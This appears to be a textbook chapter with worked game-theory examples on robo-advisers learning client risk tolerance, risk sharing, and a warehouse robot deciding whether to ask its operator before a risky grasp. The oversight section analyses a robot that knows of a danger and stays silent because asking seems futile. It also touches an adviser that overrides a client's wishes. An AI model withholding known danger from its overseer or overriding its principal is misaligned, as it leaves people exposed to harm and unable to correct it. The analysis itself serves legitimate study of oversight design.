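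A passenger who is honestly mistaken about her risk aversion does as badly as one who lies about it. If a cautious passenger sincerely calls herself relaxed, the taxi takes route A, and she either accepts a score of 50 or overrides for 44. A better-designed taxi would treat her answer as evidence. Suppose the two types are equally likely, and 90 per cent of relaxed passengers and half of cautious ones describe themselves as relaxed. If a passenger says she is relaxed, the probability that she is right is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. That is below the two-thirds at which A becomes the better default for a single ride, so the taxi should choose B whatever she answers.

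## An automated investment adviser and a client with a different tolerance for risk

An investor who misjudges her own risk aversion can hold the wrong portfolio for years. Most *robo-advisers*, programs that manage a client's savings automatically, ask about risk in an online questionnaire, and the answers are unreliable. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which six standard questionnaires gave only weakly correlated results for the same investor.

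If the provider earns a fixed fee, its adviser can adopt the client's objective. Only her hidden θ then prevents the two from acting as one decision maker. A provider that bears part of the gains or losses has its own tolerance for risk, so it and the client may want different investments.

### Learning from the client's choices

The adviser that Alsabah and colleagues design learns θ by watching the client invest. Each month it either picks a portfolio for her or asks her to pick one. A portfolio puts a share w of her money in stocks and the rest in a safe asset, and she scores it by its expected return minus θ times the variance. The best share is

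w = (μ − r) / (2θσ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the return on stocks and r is the safe return. In one of the market conditions they simulate, stocks return 0.875 per cent a month on average with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, and the safe asset returns 0.2 per cent. A client with θ = 5 should then hold 42 per cent in stocks, and an adviser that sees her choose 42 per cent can work backwards to θ = 5. (These values of θ are much larger than the taxi passenger's because monthly returns are small fractions.)

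But the client makes mistakes. In the model, each choice reflects a random value of θ that equals her true value only on average. On a nervous day she might act as if θ were 7 and hold 30 per cent in stocks, and on a bold day as if it were 3 and hold 70 per cent. The adviser converts each choice into a value of θ and averages the values to get 5, which implies a holding of 42 per cent. Averaging the holdings instead would give 50 per cent, which is too much for her.

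Asking also takes her time. Alsabah and colleagues assume an hour a month, valued at $29.51 based on median household income in the United States. That is 0.08 per cent of an average account of $37,500. The best portfolio for θ = 5 scores 0.342 per cent a month, 0.142 points more than the safe asset alone. Holding 30 per cent in stocks lowers the score by 0.012 points, and holding 70 per cent lowers it by 0.062. In any one month, asking therefore costs more than either mistake, and it is worthwhile only because the adviser can use the answer in later months.

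Their algorithm asks the client to choose the first few times each market condition occurs. After that it invests without her, using the average θ from her choices in that condition. The simulation has three conditions, each lasting about a year at a time. With five requests per condition, the adviser's yearly results were within two years close to those of an adviser that knew θ from the start. Over five years it also did better than a client who chose every portfolio alone, even with her cost of choosing set to zero, because averaging removes much of the effect of her mistakes.

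Five answers are enough because the adviser doesn't need to know θ precisely. If the client's mistakes are spread evenly up to 3 either side of the true value, the average of five answers has a typical error of about 0.8, which costs her less than 0.01 per cent a month. The theoretical guarantee is for a much stricter goal, finding her exact value on a grid with steps of 0.1. For a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the paper's upper bound is about 24,800 requests per market condition, or more than 2,000 years of monthly questions.

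Much of the adviser's advantage comes from the hour it saves. For an account of $375,000, that hour costs only 0.008 per cent, so investing alone looks much less wasteful. The simulated adviser also knows the probability of every market outcome, which no real adviser does.

This model does not need a game, because the client treats each request as a separate decision and ignores what the adviser will infer. A client who considered those inferences might exaggerate today's choice to make up for a mistake last month. The adviser would then need her rule for choosing to interpret her choices, as the kitchen robot did.

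### How often to consult the client

A client's risk aversion can change, for instance when she loses her job. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, ask how many months an adviser should leave between consultations. If it waits too long, it misses such changes. If it consults her often, her answers mostly reflect recent market news. In the model, she reports her true risk aversion multiplied by

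exp(−βz),

where z is the average monthly return since the last consultation minus its expected value, and β is her sensitivity to recent returns.

Suppose her true value is 5 and β = 4. She reports 5.7 after a quarter in which stocks return 10 percentage points less than expected, and 4.4 after one in which they return 10 points more. If the adviser consulted her monthly, she would report 7.5 after a single month that fell 10 points short. Over longer periods, good and bad months partly cancel out.

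The paper measures the average relative error in the adviser's estimate of 1/θ. With β = 4, a market volatility of 20 per cent a year and a 5 per cent chance each month of a personal shock, its approximate formula gives an error of 18 per cent for monthly or yearly consultations and 12 per cent for one every four months. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou prove that a single consultation interval minimises this approximate error. That interval is longer for clients who react strongly to recent returns and shorter for those whose circumstances change often. They note that Wealthfront, a large robo-adviser, lets clients change their risk score at most once a month and encourages those who attempt more than three changes a year to try another manager.

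However, this trade-off depends on the adviser using the reported value uncorrected. The adviser has the same returns data as the client, so given the value of β it could divide out the bias and consult her every month without harm. In the paper's second interpretation, the client overrides the proposed portfolio and the adviser has to comply. Having the value of β does not help in that case, and consulting her less often works because it gives her fewer chances to act on her mood.

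The same paper considers an adviser that goes against the client's wishes. Clients tend to sell stocks in a recession, when the expected reward for holding them is usually higher, so an adviser that refused to sell could earn a better return for the risk taken. But it would be pursuing an objective that the client does not have at the time. *Human-machine interaction models and stochastic optimization* (Zariphopoulou, 2020) describes robo-advising as a cooperative game with asymmetric and incomplete information, but that description applies only while the adviser is trying to follow the client's preferences.

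### Scoring a recommendation

A client may find it easier to judge one proposal than to choose from a list or put a number on her risk aversion. In *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026), the adviser describes an investment by its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client scores it before anyone knows the result, and says whether it is too cautious or too bold. The adviser then revises its estimate of her risk aversion and proposes another investment, repeating these steps until the score passes her threshold.

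The score comes from *rejection sampling*, a way for a computer to sample from one probability distribution by sampling from another and discarding some of the results. In the model, the client's preferences define a distribution f over amounts to invest, with its peak at her ideal amount. The adviser's estimate defines another distribution, g. A recommendation to invest s scores

f(s) / (c × g(s)),

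where c is the highest value of f/g over the range of amounts under consideration. If the adviser's estimate is right, f and g are the same and the score is 1. The further the estimate is from the truth in either direction, the lower the score.

In one of Wang and Wong's examples, a stock gains 15 per cent with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 10 per cent, and the adviser considers values of risk aversion from 3 to 7. A client whose risk aversion is 5 would ideally invest 1.00 units of money. If the adviser estimates 5.5, it recommends 0.91, which scores about 80 per cent under Wang and Wong's formula. If it estimates 7, it recommends 0.72, which scores about 16 per cent. An estimate below 5 could also score 80 per cent, so the adviser needs to know whether its estimate is too high or too low. With that information and an exact score, it can identify her risk aversion in one round.

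Because real feedback is noisy, Wang and Wong compare an adviser that uses only the latest answer with one that averages all the answers so far. Suppose each answer implies a value anywhere within 1 of the truth, and the client accepts only estimates within 0.2 of it. The latest-answer adviser succeeds one time in five, so it needs five attempts on average. The averaging adviser's typical error falls to 0.19 after nine answers and continues to shrink. In one pair of simulated runs with the same random shocks, the latest-answer adviser scored 99.4 per cent in the fourth round but dropped to 43.1 per cent in the fifth. The averaging adviser rose from 69.3 per cent in the second round to 99.7 per cent in the ninth.

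Between consultations, the adviser keeps the range of risk aversion consistent with the last accepted score and recalculates its recommendation when the market outlook changes. Errors in the estimated risk aversion affect the recommendation more in a promising market. If the probability of a gain rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap between the recommendations for risk aversions of 5 and 5.5 grows from 0.09 to 0.13. Wang and Wong simulate clients whose scores follow the formula apart from the noise, but nobody has yet shown that real people's ratings follow it.

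### When the provider bears part of the cost

Suppose a client has to meet an uncertain future expense and can choose between two plans. Plans A and B have the same figures as the taxi's two routes, but in thousands of pounds: expected costs of 30 and 35, and variances of 400 and 100. The client has the cautious passenger's θ of 0.05, and the provider has the relaxed passenger's 0.01. If each judges the whole cost, the client prefers B (40 against 50) and the provider prefers A (34 against 36).

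The disagreement can disappear if they divide the cost. Someone who bears a share α of a cost bears α times its mean but only α² times its variance. If the client bears α and the provider bears the rest, their scores add up to

m + [0.05α² + 0.01(1 − α)²] v,

where m is the plan's expected cost and v its variance. The bracket is smallest when α = 1/6, and it then equals 1/120.

| Plan | Client's score for 1/6 | Provider's score for 5/6 | Total |
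|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.56 | 27.78 | 33.33 |
| B | 5.97 | 29.86 | 35.83 |

Both now prefer A, and with these shares they would agree on any other pair of plans. The client's score is her 1/6 share of a total, which is the plan's expected cost plus 1/120 (0.05 × 1/6) times its variance. The provider's score is its 5/6 share of the same total, because 0.01 × 5/6 is also 1/120. A plan that lowers one score therefore lowers the other.

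The provider needs a fee for taking on most of the cost. With a fee of 30, the client's score for plan A is 35.56, compared with 40 if she paid for plan B on her own, and the provider has a net gain of 2.22. The fee is the same for both plans, so it does not affect which one they prefer.

### When a group can choose like one person

In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) asked when a group that shares the outcome of a joint decision can choose as if it were one person. Wilson distinguished syndicates, whose members each have their own utility function, from the teams of Marschak and Radner, whose members share one.

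Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, restate his result for members who agree on all the probabilities. If u(w) is a member's utility from wealth w, her *risk tolerance* is −u′(w)/u″(w). The result requires every member's tolerance to be a linear function of wealth, with the same slope b:

Tᵢ(w) = bw + aᵢ.

The members should then share all risks in fixed proportions, after any fixed payments between them. The group should make the same choices as one person with risk tolerance bw + Σaᵢ, no matter how its members divide the money.

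This works because efficient sharing divides each additional pound of gain or loss among the members in proportion to their tolerance for risk. With equal slopes, a change in the group's wealth changes everyone's tolerance by the same percentage, so the proportions stay the same.

The client and the provider meet the condition with b = 0. When costs are Gaussian, expected cost plus θ times variance is the exact score for someone with a constant tolerance of 1/(2θ). The client's tolerance is therefore 10 and the provider's is 50, so they share the cost in the ratio 10 to 50. Their combined tolerance is 60, so the pair's coefficient on variance is 1/(2 × 60) = 1/120.

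Now suppose the client's tolerance equals her wealth, as it does with logarithmic utility, while the provider's remains 50, and plan B's expected cost is 30.6. If their bargain leaves her with 100, the pair's tolerance is about 150, and B is better, scoring 30.93 against 31.33 for A. If it leaves her with 400, their tolerance is about 450, and A is better, scoring 30.44 against 30.71 for B. The better plan depends on how they divide the money, so they cannot choose a plan first and settle the division later.

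Groups outside Wilson's class can also make choices that would look irrational if an individual made them. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that, in almost every starting position, there are two gambles that such a group would reject individually, even though it would accept a lottery that picks one of them at random. This can make sense if each gamble favours a different member, because the lottery gives both members a chance.

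### Costs that nobody can divide

Pratt and Zeckhauser consider only money, which a contract can divide. If a taxi is 20 minutes late, no contract can transfer five-sixths of the passenger's delay to the operator. Suppose the client and provider both care about the whole of such a cost. They disagree again, and one of them has to give way. A planner who minimised the sum of their scores would in effect use the average of their coefficients, 0.03. Plan A would score 42 and plan B 38, so the planner would choose B against the provider's wishes. When the pair could divide the cost, their joint coefficient was 1/120, lower than either member's.

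Money can sometimes help. If the operator pays the passenger enough for each minute of delay to make up fully for the lost time, they have divided the value of the delay. But money can rarely make up fully for a serious injury.

### When beliefs differ

A division of the cost that suits both parties' tolerance for risk may still fail if they disagree about the facts. Suppose the client expects plan A to cost 34, while the provider still expects 30. Her one-sixth share of A now scores 6.22, against 5.97 for B, so she prefers B, while the provider prefers A.

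They can resolve this by betting on the cost as well as sharing it. The client thinks A will be expensive, so she values a contract that pays her if A's cost is high. If their beliefs are Gaussian and differ only in the mean cost of A, then under the best such contract the pair chooses like one person who expects A to cost (10 × 34 + 50 × 30)/60, or 30.67, and therefore picks A. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had already derived explicit formulas for combining a group's risk preferences and probabilities in a special case.

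Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, describe two investors with logarithmic utility who disagree about an outcome s between 0 and 1. One thinks every value is equally likely, and the other has the density 2s, which favours high values. They can share their payoffs so that the pair acts like one investor with the average density, ½ + s. At s = 0.75, the first gets 40 per cent of the payoff and the second, who thought this outcome more likely, gets 60 per cent. But if the second investor has square-root utility instead, no single utility function and set of beliefs describes the pair under the corresponding sharing arrangement.

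*The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) shows that when beliefs differ, a group can act as one person if each member's share is linear in the payoff. Linear sharing is necessary only if every subgroup must also be able to act as one person. Wilson had claimed that it was always necessary when beliefs differ.

Different beliefs cause a further problem when a machine acts for both parties over time. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell show that an efficient policy gradually gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what happens. Suppose the client and the provider start with equal weights, and the client puts the probability of a market fall at 20 per cent while the provider puts it at 60 per cent. When the machine plans for each outcome, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned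 to that outcome. The provider therefore has three times the client's weight after a fall, and the client has twice the provider's weight if there is no fall. Both may accept this beforehand because each trusts its own forecast, but the party that loses weight would like to renegotiate once the outcome is known.

### A reason to exaggerate

A group can use these rules only if it knows each member's tolerance for risk. If the adviser has to ask the client for hers, her answer may depend on how the adviser will use it.

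Suppose the cost cannot be divided and the adviser averages the client's stated θ with its own value of 0.01. Plans A and B tie at θ = 1/60, or about 0.0167, as the taxi's routes did. A client with θ = 0.02 assigns A a cost of 38 and B a cost of 37, so she prefers B. If she reports her θ truthfully, the average is 0.015 and the adviser chooses A. If she reports 0.03, the average is 0.02 and the adviser chooses B. If the adviser instead used only her stated θ, she would do best to report it truthfully, as the taxi passenger did.

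Averaging also gives the provider little protection. A client who knows the rule can state 2θ − 0.01, which makes the average equal her own θ, as long as the stated value isn't negative. Only clients who are honest or don't know the rule get the compromise. If the adviser discounts high answers, clients who notice will give higher ones.

Dividing the cost does not alone remove the client's incentive to misreport θ. With plan A and a fixed fee of 30, a client with θ = 0.05 who claims 0.09 bears a tenth of the cost instead of a sixth, and her score falls from 35.56 to 33.20. The provider can prevent this by setting the fee equal to its own score for the part it takes on, plus a fixed profit. Her score is then the pair's total plus a constant, and an honest answer leads to the shares that minimise it. Excluding the profit, her score is 33.33 if she tells the truth and 33.44 if she claims 0.09.

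### An investor and her later self

Even if an adviser knows the client's θ, it may not be clear which of her wishes to follow. A client who judges plans by mean and variance can choose one that she will later want to abandon, like the taxi passenger who planned to circle the block.

Suppose she invests for two months and scores her total gain by its mean minus 0.05 times its variance. Each month, a unit of stock gains 3 or loses 1 with equal probability, so its gain has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. Taken alone, the second month's gain from x units scores x − 0.2x², which is highest at 2.5 units whatever happened in the first month.

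At the start, however, the best plan is to hold 3.125 units in the first month, then 1.25 units after a gain or 3.75 after a loss. Holding more after a loss brings the average total after a loss closer to the average total after a gain, which lowers the variance, as circling did for the journey times. After the first month, the planned holding scores 0.94 in either case, while 2.5 units would score 1.25, so she changes her mind.

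| Approach | First month | After a gain | After a loss | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a plan and keep to it | 3.125 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.81 |
| Make the plan, then change it | 3.125 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.42 |
| Allow for the later change | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

The last row is the outcome of a game between the investor and her later self. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou use this approach, which they credit to earlier work on time-inconsistent control, including a general framework by Björk and Murgoci. They treat the client in each period as a separate player who chooses only that period's investment. The calculation starts with the last player, who solves an ordinary one-period problem. The player before her makes the best choice given that answer, and so on back to the first. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, so no later self has a reason to depart from it.

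The game is unnecessary if the client can bind herself to the original plan, which scores higher at the start. But after a loss, that plan requires the adviser to hold 3.75 units when she now wants 2.5, so an adviser that always follows her latest instructions can't carry it out. The conflict also disappears if she judges her final wealth by expected utility with a fixed utility function, because the plan that is best at the start then remains best later.

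In the paper's full model, the client's risk aversion, θ, also changes with the market. Suppose θ falls to about 0.036 after a gain and rises to about 0.083 after a loss. Her later self will then hold 3.5 units after a gain and 1.5 after a loss, which widens the range of possible totals. Her earlier self should therefore hold 2 units in the first month instead of 2.5, even though θ is still 0.05 then.

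## A warehouse robot that knows of a danger its operator cannot see

The kitchen robot, the taxi and the investment adviser all had to work out something that only the person knew. A machine can also have information that the person lacks. A warehouse robot with depth cameras and force sensors may detect that a shelf bracket is giving way, while its operator, looking up from the floor, sees an ordinary rack. Whether the robot should reach for the top shelf depends on the state of the bracket and on how much an accident would matter to the operator compared with a quick delivery, which only she knows.

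Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models this as a team problem. The robot proposes a fast grasp and then either *plays* (goes ahead at once) or *asks*. The operator chooses to *trust* or *oversee* before she sees whether the robot has asked. She can stop the grasp only if the robot asks and she oversees; otherwise it goes ahead. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, introduced these four options in a model without private information.

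Tong gives the following probabilities and rewards for the grasp.

| Outcome | Reward | Probability if the rack is unsound | Probability if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Item drops | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normal pick, rack unstable later | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Pick 30 per cent faster | +500 | 0 | 0.80 |

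The expected reward is therefore −840 if the rack is unsound and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the probability of an unsound rack at 0.30, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Stopping the grasp yields 0, so she trusts the robot. Asking reduces the reward by 100, so a robot that expects her to trust it anyway has no reason to ask. It goes ahead even when it knows the rack is unsound, although she would stop it if she knew too. The pair then loses 840 on average.

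### When a question is worth its cost

Some operators would let the grasp go ahead even on an unsound rack. Tong's model has two types of operator. The cautious type has the rewards in the table. The other type never does worse by letting the grasp go ahead, whatever the state of the rack. The robot doesn't know which type it is working with and assigns probability b to the cautious type, with b = 0.5 in the example.

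Suppose the two have agreed that the robot asks only when it has found the rack unsound. A question then proves the danger. A cautious operator stops the grasp, which saves 840, and the other type lets it continue. On an unsound rack, asking gains 840b on average and costs 100, so it is worthwhile if

b > 100/840, or about 0.12.

With b = 0.5, the gain is 420 − 100 = 320 for each unsound rack. Since 30 per cent of racks are unsound, the average gain per rack is 0.3 × 320 = 96.

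The threshold does not depend on how common unsound racks are, because the robot inspects the rack before deciding whether to ask. If only one rack in a hundred were unsound, the robot should still ask about that one, although the average gain would fall to 3.2.

Asking about every rack would be worse. A question would then carry no information, so the cautious operator would go back to her estimate of 0.30 and let the grasp continue, and each question would add 100 to the shared cost without any benefit. Tong proves that asking only about unsound racks is the team optimum whenever b is above the threshold.

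### The region of avoidable harm

Now suppose the operator decides as if the robot's question told her nothing about the rack, a rule Tong calls *myopic*. If she gives probability q to the rack being unsound, she expects 430 − 1,270q from the grasp, so she is willing to stop it only if q is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

The robot then asks only if b is above 0.12 and q is above 0.34, whereas in the team optimum it asks whenever b is above 0.12. When b is above 0.12 and q is 0.34 or less, the robot knows of a danger that a question could avert but stays silent because the question would not change her decision. The warehouse, with q = 0.30, is just inside this region.

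| Probability that the rack is unsound | Average reward, myopic operator | Average reward, agreed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 303 | 377 |
| 0.30 | 49 | 271 |
| 0.35 | 244.5 | 244.5 |

These averages are for a cautious operator. When the share of unsound racks is 0.35, the myopic operator is worried enough to stop the grasp whenever the robot asks. The robot asks only about unsound racks, so she does as well as under the agreed protocol. If better maintenance cut the share to 0.30, she would be confident enough to ignore the questions, and her average reward would drop from 244.5 to 49.

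Giving her more information can do similar harm. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a human and an AI system that share a payoff and each have private information. It proves that if the human does not update her beliefs when the system defers to her, making her better informed can lower the payoff. Suppose that 35 per cent of racks are unsound and the warehouse fits a warning lamp that only the operator can see. The lamp is green for 90 per cent of sound racks but also for half of the unsound ones. When it is green, the probability that the rack is unsound falls to 0.23, so she lets the robot go ahead even if it asks. Half of the dangerous grasps now go ahead, and the average reward for a cautious operator falls from 244.5 to 97.5. An operator who updated her beliefs when the robot asked would stop those grasps whatever the lamp showed.

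### Reasoning about a question that has not arrived

The order of moves makes the myopic mistake more likely. The operator chooses between trusting and overseeing before she knows whether the robot has asked, so she has to work out in advance what a question would mean.

In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) tested this kind of reasoning with a voting game. They drew a ball from a jar of red and blue balls, and a participant and two computers voted on its colour. The participant earned $2 if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. They always voted red if it was red, and sometimes voted red if it was blue. The participant could not see the ball but knew these rules. Her vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so she should always have voted blue. Without feedback, 79 per cent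 of participants failed to do this even after several rounds.

When other participants saw the computers' votes before choosing, only 22 per cent failed. Esponda and Vespa then gave the participants who had succeeded the original version, with the votes hidden, and 79 per cent of them failed. Most of those who could draw the inference after seeing the votes could not do so when they had to imagine them.

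*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) formalises this pattern in a theory where players learn from the actions they observe but neglect what unobserved actions would reveal. Applied to the warehouse, the theory suggests that an operator who sets a switch to "trust" at the start of her shift will tend to base her decision on the +49, while one who sees the robot stop and ask is more likely to realise that something is wrong. The voting experiment involved neither robots nor danger, so it supports this prediction only indirectly.

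### Two rational players who never communicate

An operator who ignores questions may be responding as well as she can to the robot's rule. Suppose the robot never asks and the operator always trusts it. A question would add 100 to the shared cost without changing what she does, so the robot is right not to ask. She would gain nothing by choosing to oversee, because no question ever arrives. This is a Nash equilibrium, like the carriers' "both right", and its average cost is 96 higher than that of the agreed protocol.

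The equilibrium holds even if she sees the question before choosing. Bayes' rule does not determine what she should believe after an event she gave zero probability. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that the usual equilibrium concept allows any belief after a signal that nobody sends, provided the response is optimal for that belief. She can treat an unexpected question as a software glitch, keep her estimate at 0.30 and let the grasp go ahead.

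When messages are free, there is always a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that it exists even when the sender has no reason to lie. Better channels do not remove it. In one example from Garber and colleagues, only the human knows which of two operating systems she has, and only her assistant knows which of them a piece of code will run on. Without messages, their best average payoff is 1.75. If the assistant could send a free message naming the system the code runs on, they could reach 2. Garber and colleagues prove that extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, because the pair can leave them unused, but for the same reason extra messages do not guarantee any improvement.

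In the warehouse, however, each question costs 100, which makes an equilibrium in which the robot stays silent harder to sustain. Only a robot that has found a danger could gain by asking, because if the rack is sound, the best outcome is that the grasp goes ahead anyway and the pair incurs an extra cost of 100. An operator who works this out should treat even an unexpected question as proof of danger, and a robot that has found one should then ask. This argument applies the *intuitive criterion*, which Sobel defines as giving zero probability to types that could never gain by departing from the equilibrium.

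The argument would fail if asking questions carried no penalty. The robot could ask about one rack in ten at random, whether or not the rack was sound. The operator would correctly infer nothing from its questions, and none of them would be unexpected. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that the standard refinements cannot choose between equilibria when messages carry no penalty, because any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use.

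The cost of asking also rules out a reversed code, in which the robot asks only about sound racks. The robot would incur a cost of 100 to get permission it doesn't need, so it would stop asking. A reversed code was possible with the carriers' nudge and in the paperclip game.

Under the intuitive criterion, the operator has to know what a question costs and what the robot's objective is, and then work out why it would ask when it never has before. But asking is still worthwhile if it has more than a 12 per cent chance of stopping the grasp. With half of operators cautious, about 24 per cent of the cautious ones have to respond.

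### Learning from accidents

If the same robot and operator work together for many rounds, a myopic operator's estimate of the danger can rise above 0.34. Her rule then leads to the same actions as the team optimum. Tong analyses two ways the estimate can rise this far.

She can learn from what happens when the robot goes ahead. Let q₀ be her initial estimate and q\* the threshold. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q), because each outcome then adds a fixed amount. The distance to cover is

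L = ln[q\*/(1 − q\*)] − ln[q₀/(1 − q₀)].

If the rack is unsound, each grasp adds on average

η = Σ p(o) ln[p(o)/r(o)],

where p(o) and r(o) are the probabilities of outcome o with an unsound and a sound rack. Let M be the largest amount that a single outcome can add. The expected number of grasps before her estimate passes the threshold, E[τ], then satisfies

L/η ≤ E[τ] ≤ (L + M)/η.

The lower bound is the distance divided by the average step. The upper bound allows for the last step overshooting the threshold by up to M.

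These bounds apply only if every outcome possible with an unsound rack is also possible with a sound one, which is not true in the warehouse. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the rack is unsound, and one of the two happens in 90 per cent of dangerous grasps. In the other 10 per cent the pick looks normal, but that outcome is twice as likely with an unsound rack, so it raises her estimate from 0.30 to 0.46. One grasp is therefore always enough, although it loses 840 on average.

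Learning takes longer when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that a successful pick is worth 1,700 and a dropped load costs 11,000, and that loads drop in 20 per cent of grasps from an unsound rack and 10 per cent from a sound one. The expected rewards are again −840 and +430, so the threshold is the same, but L = 0.178, η = 0.044 and M = 0.693. It now takes an average of between 4 and 20 dangerous grasps before she would stop one.

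### Questions that become credible

The robot can also ask about every unsound rack from the start, even though the operator will ignore its first question. In this part of Tong's analysis, the operator responds one round late. She trusts the robot in the current round because her estimate is still 0.30. Afterwards she takes the question as proof of danger, and if she is cautious, she stops every later grasp.

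Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as one now. Asking costs 100 in every round. In exchange, the pair avoids a loss of 840 in every round after the first if the operator is cautious. Compared with a robot that never asks, the total gain on an unsound rack is

(840γb − 100)/(1 − γ).

If stopping a grasp also had a cost, we would subtract it from the 840. The gain is positive when b is above 100/(840γ), which is the one-round threshold divided by γ. With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from about 0.12 to 0.13, and the gain at b = 0.5 is 2,780.

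Tong acknowledges that this policy isn't the best available, because the robot keeps asking even when the operator is the type that never objects. A robot that stopped asking once she had let a grasp continue in the second round would gain 3,185.

A robot that never asks is also a weak standard of comparison. Tong leaves open how early questions compare in general with learning from outcomes, but the warehouse example is simple enough to work out. The first grasp goes ahead whether or not the robot asks, and its outcome is enough to make the operator willing to stop the next one. The early question therefore adds 100 to the cost and achieves nothing. With the ambiguous evidence, the early question does much better, because it replaces at least three further dangerous grasps on average.

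Early questions are also limited because the operator can treat one as proof of danger only if she already knows that the robot asks about unsound racks and no others. The repeated rounds give her time to use this knowledge, but the analysis does not explain how she acquired it. Learning from outcomes does not require a prior agreement about what questions mean.

### What the model leaves out

The racks in the model never change, so an unsound rack stays unsound and a toppled stack does not affect the next round. Tong makes this assumption to obtain exact results, and leaves open the case in which one grasp changes the conditions for the next. A real bracket might hold twice and fail the third time, or someone might repair it.

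The one-round delay is also an assumption. If the operator could respond to a question in the same round, she would stop the first dangerous grasp too. A designer could allow this by having the robot wait for her answer, but the waiting time would be part of the cost of asking.

The threshold of 0.12 also depends on the operator's type being unrelated to the condition of the rack. If cautious operators kept their racks in better repair, a robot that found an unsound one would be less likely to be working for a cautious operator, and its question would be less likely to stop the grasp. Tong reports no experiment with people or robots, so the numbers illustrate how the model works but don't measure how often such failures happen.

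### An agreed meaning

In this game, the robot and the operator reach the team optimum when both know that a question from the robot means danger and the operator can act on it in time. The coordinator's single optimisation then describes their behaviour, even though neither learns everything the other knows. The robot does not need to know the operator's type, because her response to the question takes it into account.

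The meaning does not have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the robot ask about every unsound rack and also about a share a of the sound ones. Each false alarm costs 100 for the question and, if the operator is cautious, a good pick worth 430. The average gain from the protocol falls from 96 to

96 − 0.7a(0.5 × 430 + 100) = 96 − 220.5a,

which is positive as long as a is below about 0.44. A cautious operator should still stop the grasp when asked until a reaches about 0.84, because a question still raises the probability of danger above 0.34. Between those two values she is right to respond to each question, but the pair would do better if the robot never asked.

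Farrell and Rabin argue that people who share a language will not get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, because they start from the usual meaning of the words and then consider whether the speaker has a reason to lie. They call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it exactly when it is true. A warning about the rack is self-signalling, since a false one could make the robot and the operator lose a good pick. A request for approval has no such fixed meaning, because a robot might ask for approval routinely. If the screen instead read "The bracket is failing and the stack will fall", the operator could understand the danger without knowing the robot's rule for asking.

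## Shared control of a vehicle by a driver and an automatic controller

A driver and a lane-keeping system act on the same car all the time, so the system cannot stop and ask, as the warehouse robot could before it reached for the shelf. In *Individual Driver Modeling via Optimal Selection of Steering Primitives*, Flad, Trautmann and colleagues describe a system that works in parallel with the driver by adding its own torque to the steering wheel. To choose that torque, the system must predict how the driver will steer, and her steering depends in turn on the torque she feels.

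Engineers often model the driver and controller as players in a *differential game*, a dynamic game whose state follows a differential equation. *Cooperative Shared Control Driver Assistance Systems Based on Motion Primitives* uses one for a steering assistant. Na and Cole, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, study a related system called *active front steering*, which adds its own steering angle to the driver's. When its sensors detect an obstacle, the system plans a path around it and steers the car along that path, which may differ from the one the driver has chosen.

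### Steering around the same pothole

Na and Cole distinguish four ways the driver and the controller might interact. In the first, each plans as if the other were not there. In the second, each allows for the other's steering while both act at once, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. In the third, one leads and the other follows. In the fourth, the controller takes the driver's target path into account, and the two cooperate.

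Suppose a pothole lies straight ahead. The driver steers for a line half a metre to its left, and the controller for a line half a metre to its right. The car's sideways speed is the sum of their two inputs. Each party chooses its input to minimise the car's squared distance from that party's line plus the square of that input, integrated over the next four seconds.

If the driver and the controller ignore each other, both begin with an input of about 0.5. The inputs cancel, and the car goes straight into the pothole. If each plans its inputs in advance and allows for the other's, both begin with an input of 2, because each has to overcome the other as well as move the car. These inputs also cancel, and the car still hits the pothole. Na and Cole describe the same kind of escalation, in which a driver turns the wheel further when a controller counteracts her steering.

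The conflict here comes from the different target lines. But even if the driver and the controller have the same target line, they may not steer as a single planner would.

### The model in symbols

Most of this work uses *linear-quadratic* games, in which the car responds linearly to steering and each objective is quadratic. The car's motion follows

dx/dt = Ax + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂,

and party i minimises

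Jᵢ = ∫ (xᵀQᵢx + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ) dt.

The vector x lists the car's deviations from its intended path, such as its sideways distance and heading error. The driver's input is u₁ and the controller's is u₂. The matrix A describes how the deviations change when nobody steers, and B₁ and B₂ describe the effect of each input. Qᵢ sets the weight of each deviation in party i's objective, and Rᵢ sets the weight of that party's own effort.

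Na and Cole use a version with discrete time steps and five state variables, including the car's sideways speed and rate of turn. It applies at constant speed and assumes the driver knows exactly how the car responds. They think this is generally true of expert drivers, and possibly of ordinary drivers with long practice in a particular car.

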